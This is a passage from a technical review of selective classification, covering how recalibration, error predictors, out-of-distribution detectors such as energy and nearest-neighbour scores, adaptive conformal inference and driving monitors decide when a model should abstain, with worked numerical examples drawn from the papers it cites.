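Recalibration corrects overconfidence, but most methods apply the same increasing function to every score, which keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose four answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and recalibration changes these to 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.75, the system now gives one answer instead of three. But at 50% coverage it gives the same two answers as before, with the same risk. The risk-coverage curve and the area under it (AURC) therefore stay the same.

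Some methods of correcting confidence scores make the order of the scores worse. Histogram binning gives every score within a range the same new value, so a system that can accept only some of those answers has to choose among them at random. Correcting the scores separately for each region can instead put inputs from different regions in a better order.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all the raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax. With two classes, this never changes how inputs rank by confidence, because the score depends only on the difference between the two outputs. With three or more classes, the ranking can change. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3 and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3, the second does, 0.428 against 0.411.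 Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between the top class and the others. This lowers the first input's confidence more because both of its other classes gain a lot, while the second input's runner-up was already almost level with its top class.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. But the inputs stay swapped past that temperature, so the argument doesn't show how many pairs a given T reorders. As T approaches zero, the order approaches a ranking by the gap between the two largest raw outputs. Ranking by that gap nearly halved the AURC of CLIP on ImageNet. Temperature could therefore matter considerably for some networks with many classes, although correcting overconfidence requires raising T rather than lowering it.

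Experiments on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes provide the better evidence for a small effect. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the excess AURC slightly. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks, reduced it most.

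Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the classifier's answers, so their success doesn't show that a separate record of failures would help. *Towards Better Selective Classification* raises a similar doubt about several well-known methods that add a part to the network for deciding when to abstain. It attributes their good results to training that produced a better classifier, and finds that using the classifier's own scores to select which inputs to answer works better than using the added part.

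### Can anything else predict the errors better?

A map can improve the order only if it contains information about the model's errors that the score lacks. An engineer can test for this by training an error predictor on labelled cases and checking whether it predicts errors on new cases better than the model's own estimate does. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, work out when an error predictor can do this for yes-or-no questions.

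A model that gives "yes" a probability of p also implicitly predicts its own loss. If the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), the predicted average loss is p(1 − p). An error predictor has an advantage if it predicts the loss with a smaller mean squared error than p(1 − p) does.

Suppose a model gives every patient a probability of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and the groups are equally large. The model is calibrated overall, and its predictions imply an expected loss of 0.16 for everyone. The true average loss is 0.10 in group A and 0.22 in group B. An error predictor that uses group membership can predict both averages, which gives it an advantage of 0.06², or 0.0036. But anyone with this information can also correct the model by changing its probability to 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, which removes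 the error predictor's advantage.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a general version. Their measure of miscalibration within groups is

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{c}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p(x))\,c(x)]\,\bigr|,$$

where y is the outcome and each function c gives more weight to some inputs than to others. The functions come from comparing each error predictor in some set F with the model's own estimate. The theorem states that

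$$\tfrac12\max_{F}\,\text{advantage}\;\le\;\text{MCE}\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{F'}\,\text{advantage}},$$

where F′ also includes mixtures of the error predictors with the model's own estimate. An error predictor with an advantage therefore always reveals a group in which the model is miscalibrated. Conversely, if the model is badly miscalibrated in one of these groups, some error predictor in F′ has an advantage.

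Error predictors were tested on two bank datasets, one about credit defaults and one about marketing, using six kinds of model. They did well on poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, and best in the subgroups where calibration was worst. They had almost no advantage, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated from the start.

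The theorem supports using a single threshold in one respect, since anything learned from a map can also be used to correct the score. It also gives two cases in which a map remains useful: when a hospital cannot retrain a model it bought, and when the hospital has information that the model was not given, such as a patient's history or a doctor's observations. For example, a model can be well calibrated in every group definable from the X-ray and still be miscalibrated for patients who have had a previous operation.

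#### From predicting loss to a better order

An error predictor can estimate a model's loss better than the model itself does without ranking inputs any better. If the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, the predictor can do this just by raising the predicted error rate equally for every input, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Squared loss can also hide a model's miscalibration. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so a model that gives 0.5 to cases that are nearly all "yes" predicts its loss perfectly even though its probabilities are far too low.

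Rabanser and Papernot avoid the blind spot by predicting whether the answer is wrong. They trained a network on 80% of the training images, then used the other 20% to train a small error predictor on the network's internal representations. They repeated this throughout training and recorded how the error predictor's advantage changed from the first epoch. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 it rose considerably for ordinary softmax, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for ensembles and self-adaptive training. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, the error predictor added little only for the ensemble.

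Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence, so the remaining advantage on CIFAR-100 probably reflects real differences between inputs, and a map might help there. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that if no error predictor has an advantage, the order must be close to ideal. Their proof assumes that the set of error predictors is rich enough to include the ideal reordering, so if one small network fails to find an advantage, that is only weak evidence that the order is good.

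#### How much of the information is new

A signal can predict errors well and still add little to softmax. Shin and Kim measured this with scores based on the distance between a new image and stored training images. On one ImageNet network, comparing the image only with examples of its predicted class, instead of with all the examples, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with softmax, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already reflects most of what separates one class from another.

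The overlap was only partial. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, comparing within the predicted class still improved on softmax for every network, but comparing with all the examples made one network's ranking worse. CANARY gained more where softmax ranked badly. Differences in network design don't fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared between two versions of one network, with gains of 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC.

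Kalita and Singh found a similar overlap in their consistency score, which beat softmax in only 3 of 42 runs on networks with standard training on CIFAR-10.

A language model's hidden states may contain information that its confidence score lacks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a small network that reads a model's hidden states at each step of its reasoning. Adding this network's score to features of the written text raised the AUROC for detecting failures by 0.034 to 0.041. That is a clear gain over the text features alone, but it doesn't show how much the hidden states add to the model's own probabilities.

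### ConfidNet and the shortage of errors

An error predictor needs errors to learn from, and a good model makes few. This shortage can seriously hurt the predictor, as when ConfidNet did worse than softmax on the wildlife photographs in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) starts from the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. If this is above 1/2, the answer must be right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. With ten classes, a probability of 0.6 means the answer is right, 0.05 means it is wrong, and 0.3 could be either. The paper's network, ConfidNet, estimates this probability for new images, whose true class is unknown.

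The researchers first train the classifier and freeze it. They then add five layers that take its internal representation and output a number between 0 and 1, and train them to minimise the squared difference between this number and the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Finally, they adjust a copy of the earlier layers for this task, so the classifier's own answers don't change. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a successor that classifies music, also attaches a small network to a frozen classifier.

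ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax in all six tests, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The differences were larger on the paper's main measure, which is the share of flagged answers that are real errors, averaged as the system flags more and more answers. The table gives this measure in percent (higher is better), with ConfidNet trained on either the classifier's own training images or a held-out 10%.

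| Task | Softmax | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| House numbers | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Street scenes | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

Using held-out images improved ConfidNet's result only on CIFAR-100, although they should supply more realistic errors, as they would for Heng and Soh's map. On the first three tasks, ConfidNet then did slightly or clearly worse than softmax. The MNIST classifiers were right more than 97% of the time, so the 6,000 held-out digits contained fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones, so 5,000 held-out images contained about 1,700 errors. Holding out more images would provide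 more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

Corbière and colleagues reduce the problem by training ConfidNet to predict a graded target, the true-class probability. A right answer with a true-class probability of 0.55 gives ConfidNet more information than the label "right", because it shows that the classifier nearly failed. On CIFAR-10, training with right-or-wrong labels instead lowered the result from 49.9 to 48.0.

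### DEGRE and the limits of its evidence

In *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues report much larger gains, with an AURC 68.2% lower than that of a standard ensemble, averaged over twelve collections of medical images. They object to static thresholds and propose a "dynamic" rule learned from the ensemble's behaviour.

DEGRE averages the probabilities from an ensemble of three or five networks, then calculates the highest probability and the entropy. A small network called the gate, trained on held-out images, uses these two numbers to estimate the chance that the ensemble is wrong. The system abstains if this estimate is above a cut-off, which the researchers choose by weighing targets for accuracy, abstention and calibration. The cut-off is the same for every image, so DEGRE applies a fixed threshold to a learned score.

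The entropy of the networks' average prediction can't show whether they disagree, although Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe it as a measure of disagreement. Two networks average 0.5 for a disease whether both give it a probability of 0.5 or one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the entropy is the same in both cases.

When there are only two classes, the highest probability also determines the entropy. An average of 0.9 gives an entropy of 0.33, and an average of 0.7 gives 0.61. The gate therefore has only one piece of information, and it can change the order of the answers only by learning that some more confident answers are less reliable than some less confident ones. This could happen, but it would take enough errors to distinguish such a pattern from chance.

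The smallest dataset, of head CT scans, probably has too few images to measure the improvement reliably. Its reported abstention rates are all multiples of 1/30, so the test set probably has 30 images. One method abstained on none of them and was right 90% of the time, so the five-network ensemble made about three errors. DEGRE lowered the AURC from 0.0334 to 0.0089, but a single image can cause a change of that size. If the three errors are ranked last, the AURC is 0.007, and moving one of them up to thirteenth place raises it to 0.033. This dataset accounts for more than half of the total AURC reduction for five-network ensembles across the six datasets with detailed results.

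A larger set of brain scans shows a different problem. DEGRE had an AURC of 0.0043 there, compared with 0.0221 for a score based on training dynamics. At the cut-offs the researchers chose, DEGRE abstained on 7.4% of the scans and the other method on 6.2%, and both were right on 95.4% of the rest. An operator working near that coverage would see no benefit from DEGRE. (Two standard methods of recalibration left the ensemble's own AURC on these scans at 0.0221, as the argument about order predicts.)

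### Does it help to know which questions are ambiguous?

A map could also record where people disagree. If a question has several reasonable answers, a language model may spread its probability among them and look uncertain without being wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tests whether labels for such questions help to predict errors. One example is the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, which could be answered with either "anagram" or "dyslexia".

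They calculated six uncertainty scores for each answer and trained a small network to predict errors from one score or all six. They then trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions, and either used a label to choose between them or weighted them by a classifier's estimate of ambiguity. The table shows results for the Qwen3-14B model on a scale where 0 is a random ordering and 1 is a perfect one. Semantic entropy measures how widely several sampled answers are spread across groups of answers with the same meaning.

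| Dataset | Uncertainty scores | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that information about ambiguity improves error prediction. The gains are large when the error predictor uses semantic entropy alone but small when it uses all six scores, where the labels add only 0.001 on TriviaQA. A classifier's estimates of ambiguity often helped more than the labels, although the classifier was not very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA. Since it works from uncertainty scores, its estimates may carry information about errors as well as ambiguity. Results for the weakest of the six scores on TriviaQA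 support this reading, rising from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates but falling slightly to 0.196 with the labels.

Even the small gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose each model's settings using the same questions that produced these results. The TriviaQA labels also came from a language model. The gain was much larger, from 0.499 to 0.967, on a set of 100 yes-or-no questions. But either answer counted as right when a question was ambiguous, so the ambiguity label revealed almost directly whether the answer was right.

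Training a model to reflect the range of human answers had no consistent effect on error prediction. With all six scores on AmbigQA, this training raised the result from 0.555 to 0.560 for Qwen3-14B but lowered it from 0.632 to 0.461 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How many labelled cases a map needs

Even when the regions on a map differ, the engineer needs enough labelled cases to measure the difference. If the model is right on a share p̂ of n cases from a region, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy there is

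$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If 60% of 20 labelled cases are right, the interval runs from about 39% to 81%. With 100 cases at the same accuracy, it runs from 50% to 70%. If the system should answer only where its accuracy is at least 80%, 100 cases are enough to rule the region out, but 20 are not.

Small differences take far more data to detect. The engineer would need nearly 300 cases to distinguish an accuracy of 75% from the cut-off of 80%. But misjudging a region this close to the cut-off does little harm. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, a model that answers when it should abstain adds 0.05 to the average penalty per input in a region with 75% accuracy, compared with 0.2 in a region with 60% accuracy.

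Chance can also make a region look unreliable when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time everywhere, and an engineer divides the inputs into 50 equally large regions with 20 labelled cases each. Each region has a 17% chance of scoring below 80%, so the map would probably mark eight or nine of them as unreliable. The system would then refuse about a sixth of all inputs without lowering its error rate on the rest. Even with 100 cases per region, which requires 5,000 labelled cases, the map would still mark about three. Rare regions are harder to measure, since a region with 2% of the inputs supplies only about 100 of every 5,000 cases drawn at random.

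The engineer can compensate by moving each estimate towards the overall accuracy, for example by adding 20 imaginary cases of which 85% are right. A region with 12 right answers out of 20 then has an estimated accuracy of 29/40, or 73%, and one with 15 out of 20 just reaches 80%. This reduces the expected number of false alarms among the 50 regions from eight or nine to about three, but it also makes real failures easier to miss. A region where the model is right only 60% of the time would pass as reliable 13% of the time, compared with 5% without the adjustment.

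## Does monitoring work on inputs unlike the training data?

A map provides no information about a region without labelled cases. An error predictor has a similar limitation, because the errors it learned from were all made on familiar inputs. To detect out-of-distribution inputs, a monitor needs another signal, such as low confidence or distance from the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

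Low confidence, the simplest warning, is unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a digit classifier's confidence on pictures of clothing was arbitrary. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a large class of networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

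The proof covers ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line, which eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each raw output changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the output with the highest rate and the others therefore keeps growing, and softmax turns it into a probability close to 1.

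Suppose the two raw outputs in that last region are 2α + 1 and α + 3. The confidence in the first class is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-\alpha}},$$

which is 0.5 at α = 2, 0.95 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 10. A cut-off of 0.99 accepts everything beyond α = 6.6, and a higher cut-off only moves that point further out. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because the gap still grows without limit after division by T.

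Pixel values have a maximum, so α can't grow forever and the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues' experiments show the problem is still serious there. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on ordinary test photographs, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. When they adjusted the noise to raise the network's confidence, the average reached 1.00, although the images still looked like noise. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

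This behaviour depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data. But few engineers would replace a modern image classifier with one, so anyone using a fixed threshold needs a score other than softmax confidence for unfamiliar inputs.

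### Measuring distance from the training examples

One option is to measure distance in the network's internal representation. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do this in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the list of numbers from the layer before the output.
2. Rescale each list to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
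3. Process the new image in the same way and find its distance to the k-th nearest stored list.
4. Treat the image as unfamiliar if this distance is above a cut-off.

The method used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Unlike Heng and Soh's nearest-neighbour score, it keeps no record of which training images the network got wrong.

The cut-off also comes from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure that calculates a distance for each reference image. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is the 950th smallest distance.

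### The energy score

The energy score needs no stored images. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, calculate it from the raw outputs z₁ to z_K:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\,z_i/T},$$

where T is a temperature, usually 1. The system accepts an input if −E(x) is above a cut-off, which again comes from familiar data.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, whereas energy (E) also depends on their overall level. Raw outputs of 10, 2 and 2 give the same softmax confidence as 8, 0 and 0 (about 0.999), but −E is 10 for the first set and 8 for the second. In Liu and colleagues' example from a CIFAR-10 network, a familiar photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but −E values of 11.19 and 7.11.

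"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. But adding the same number to every raw output changes the energy without changing the training loss, so ordinary training doesn't fix the overall energy level. The link between low energy and familiar inputs is therefore empirical, and it fails in Hein and colleagues' setting. If the raw outputs are 2α + 1 and α + 3, the energy keeps falling as α grows, so the energy score rates an input as more familiar the further away it is. The nearest-neighbour method has no guarantee there either, because it rescales each representation to length 1 and so discards its original length.

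Both methods outperform softmax on ordinary test images. The table shows pass rates from Sun and colleagues for one CIFAR-10 network. The pass rate is the percentage of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. A random score would have a pass rate of 95%.

| Detector | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average of five datasets |
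|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| 50th nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four detectors on house numbers and the worst on places. An operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't use such results to choose a detector.

Unfamiliar inputs that look like the training data are the hardest to detect. Sun and colleagues reduced the average pass rate to 11.1% with a training method that groups images of the same class more tightly, but the rate was still 38.8% for CIFAR-100 images, which look much like those in CIFAR-10. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in distance methods generally. Tighter grouping doesn't always help. *Don't Collapse Your Features*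 (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each class towards a single point, makes detection worse.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of errors. Suppose a classifier that knows only cats and dogs receives 1,000 pictures, with these results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 855 (a clear photograph of a dog) | 45 (a blurred dog labelled "cat") |
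| Unfamiliar input | 60 (a cartoon dog labelled "dog") | 40 (an aeroplane labelled "cat") |

A perfect novelty detector would refuse all the unfamiliar pictures (the bottom row). This would lower the error rate from 8.5% to 5%, but it would leave all 45 errors on familiar pictures and discard 60 right answers. A perfect error predictor would refuse only the pictures the model gets wrong (the right-hand column). A real error predictor learns from familiar pictures, so it may flag blurred dogs as risky and still accept the aeroplane.

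Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish errors on familiar inputs, on changed inputs of known classes (such as cartoons), and on new classes, where every answer is wrong. They argue that if the aim is to give fewer wrong answers, engineers should judge a score on all three together, not on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

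Separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is also harder than the table suggests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an ordinary classifier often lacks the necessary information, because it learns only the features that distinguish its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so dogs and cats overlapped in its internal representation. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

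Confidence scores fail for a different reason, because they are low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so they have more than one reasonable label. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average pass rate of such scores was over 60%. Valdenegro-Toro shows for digits and clothing that averaging many runs of a network with random parts switched off doesn't remove the overlap.

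To find out how much a better distance measure could help, Li and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier labelled examples of the unfamiliar images it would be tested on, which no real detector has. On a difficult set of images outside the ImageNet classes, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the representations of a very large model trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in the representation raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made results worse on others, which is a bigger problem for detectors in use.

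One of their language results shows how easily an unfamiliar input can be mistaken for one the model gets wrong. A model trained on MultiNLI had a pass rate above 95% on SNLI, so it detected unfamiliar inputs no better than chance. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so many of the answers that passed may have been right, and a hospital or a search engine would have little reason to block those.

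### Training on unfamiliar examples

Training could give the classifier information it lacks, which changing the threshold on its score cannot do. This is the strongest argument for self-monitoring on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise adjusted to raise confidence. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the pass rate for house numbers from 78% to 12% without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to give high energy to a large collection of web images. The average pass rate over six unfamiliar datasets fell from 33.0% to 3.3%.

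The gains depend on which examples the engineer picks. Hein and colleagues' training on noise left the pass rate for CIFAR-100 images at 71%, because noise has little in common with photographs of unknown objects. Li and colleagues took a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines and added an "anything else" class containing cups and skyscrapers. The network then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.

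Such training can also make a model too cautious. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of outside images, its accuracy on altered pictures of the ten known classes fell by more than 10%. In the example above, the model would catch aeroplanes but make more mistakes on cartoon dogs.

Language models trained to abstain may face a similar limit, which would fit RLEC's poor results on obscure facts.

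### What theory says about learning to detect the unfamiliar

These failures raise the possibility that no method can work in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), a longer treatment of results from 2022, examines this possibility using PAC learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, can with high probability get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. In out-of-distribution detection, the training data contain only familiar inputs, while the test data also contain unfamiliar ones. The paper identifies a condition that any learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several scenarios.

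Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are unfamiliar. In one case, the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. The best rule is then to refuse everything above 0.9, which wrongly refuses a tenth of the familiar inputs and gives an overall error of 5%. In another case, they are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the best rule is to refuse everything below 0.1. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has to choose the same rule for both. Accepting everything from 0 to 1 gives an error of 25%. Refusing everything below 0.1 or above 0.9 gives 10%, which is twice the best possible error, and more familiar data would not reduce it.

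The example depends on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping, and on having no idea where the overlap will be. Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the earlier theory highly pessimistic and show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. This standard lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case, while the usual one requires a single amount to be enough for every case. They also give algorithms for the cases that can be learned. The theory therefore rules out a detector that works whatever the unfamiliar inputs look like, but it doesn't rule out a more limited one that is still useful.

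### When the data change after the threshold is set

A change in the mix of familiar inputs can be enough to make a fixed threshold less reliable. In the hospital example, suppose the new scanner is partly out of service, so half the X-rays now come from the old one instead of a fifth. The model is as accurate on each scanner's X-rays as before. But with the same score cut-off of 0.8, it now answers 625 out of 1,000 X-rays and gets about 119 of those wrong. Its coverage falls from 70% to 62.5%, and its risk rises from 10% to 19%.

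The system with a map answers only on scans from the new scanner. Its coverage drops from 80% to 50%, but its risk stays at 7.5%. This is an advantage of maps that treat each region separately, since a change in how common the regions are does not affect them. The advantage disappears if the hospital buys a third scanner or if the model's accuracy on the new scanner changes.

The hospital could keep a single threshold and recalculate it. Keeping coverage at 70% requires only recent scores, as in the malware system that recalculated its threshold every month. Keeping risk at 10% is harder because it normally requires new labels, but if only the mix of inputs has changed, the hospital can reweight its old ones. Each labelled X-ray from the old scanner would count 2.5 times, because that scanner's share rose from 20% to 50%, and each one from the new scanner would count 0.625 times. This gives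 the correct risk of 19% and shows that no threshold on this score can bring the risk back to 10%.

Reweighting requires a good estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. This estimate is easy to make with two scanners but difficult with whole images. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) is one attempt at the harder problem. Reweighting cannot work for a kind of input that never appeared in the labelled data.

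Direct evidence on how badly preset thresholds fail is limited. Liang and colleagues compared scores over the whole risk-coverage curve on changed data and left the choice of threshold to future work. Their results show which scores still rank inputs well after a change, but not whether a threshold chosen beforehand keeps risk at the intended level. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) mentions early experiments on models that keep learning as the data drift, in which abstaining below a fixed threshold did not significantly improve performance.

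### Adjusting the error allowance after each outcome

If the true outcomes arrive over time, a system can use them to correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal inference, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of just one. To predict a number with a 10% error allowance, the ordinary version takes the sizes of the model's past errors and finds the value that 90% of them stay below. It then adds and subtracts this value from each new prediction to get an interval. If past and future cases are interchangeable, about 90% of the intervals contain the true number. (The conformal literature calls this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with how many inputs a model answers.)

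The adaptive version changes the allowance after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the current allowance, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true number and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the allowance has no net change when 10% of intervals miss.

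Suppose the allowance starts at 0.10 and the data suddenly change. After one miss it is 0.055, and the next interval is wide enough to have contained 94.5% of past errors. A second miss lowers it to 0.01, and a third lowers it below zero, so the interval includes every possible number. After two misses, the allowance returns to 0.10 only after 18 successes in a row.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. With these settings, the error rate over T steps differs from 10% by at most 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. They used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the allowance steadier but raises the limit to 181/T, or 18 points after 1,000 steps.

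They tested the method on daily swings in share prices. The version with a fixed allowance missed its 90% target by a wide margin on some stocks, and it failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to 90% throughout. They chose the four stocks they feature from a set of twelve because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so these examples exaggerate how often adaptation is needed, but the adaptive version did well on all twelve. In a second test, they predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, ordered from east to west. Only the fixed version's success rate dropped sharply whenever the results moved into a new time zone.

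*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average over the whole stream. A system could meet a 90% guarantee without looking at its inputs, by giving an interval that includes every number nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time. The method also reacts only after errors have happened, so it can't protect the first patients scanned on a faulty machine.

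A classifier that uses these prediction sets to abstain could answer only when its set contains a single label, but the 10% allowance for misses applies to all the sets together. If 50 out of 100 sets contain one label and all ten misses fall among them, the classifier is wrong on 20% of the inputs it answers. The update also needs the true outcome every time, and Gibbs and Candès name delayed outcomes as an open problem. If a radiologist reads only the scans that the model declines, the hospital might never learn the truth about the scans the model answered, so it would also have to check a sample of those.

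### A driving monitor

A monitor for a self-driving car has to give its warning before a crash. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) describe SelfOracle, an early monitor that tries to do this. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image and then redraws it. They trained the autoencoder only on normal driving, so it should redraw unfamiliar scenes badly. SelfOracle measures the difference between the real and redrawn images, averages it over recent frames to smooth out brief disturbances, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they fitted a curve to the differences seen in normal driving and chose the value that only 5% of those differences should exceed.

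One study tested a monitor in a simulator with three driving networks on three tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. The best-known version of the monitor warned of 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road (77%) at least four seconds ahead. The weather worsened gradually, which may have made early warning easier than it would be with a sudden hazard.

Preset thresholds produced more false alarms than intended when conditions changed. A threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 4.6% in familiar conditions and 11.9% in changed ones. A stricter threshold, meant to give 1%, gave 0.2% in familiar conditions and 5.2% in changed ones, and caught only 56% of the failures.

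Most of these false alarms were for unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely. With the 5% threshold, the monitor gave 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct warnings in the changed conditions. It can't distinguish unfamiliar scenes that the car will handle safely from those it won't, because its only input is the camera image. It would give an image the same score whichever network was driving, even if one drove much better in rain. A monitor inside the driving network might do better, though these experiments didn't include one. A map of the conditions that each network handles safely could also remove many false alarms, but making it would require test drives in rain, snow and fog, which the engineers could also use to train the car.

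## Does the decision belong inside the model?

The driving experiments did not test a monitor inside the driving network. For language models, several studies from 2026 compare making the decision inside the model with making it outside. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention training with a confidence threshold applied outside the model after it has answered, starting from the same models and training questions.

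### Comparing models that answer different shares of questions

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Measured as shares of all questions, the first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% wrong answers against 8%) and the second has the higher accuracy (72% correct answers against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most sure of.

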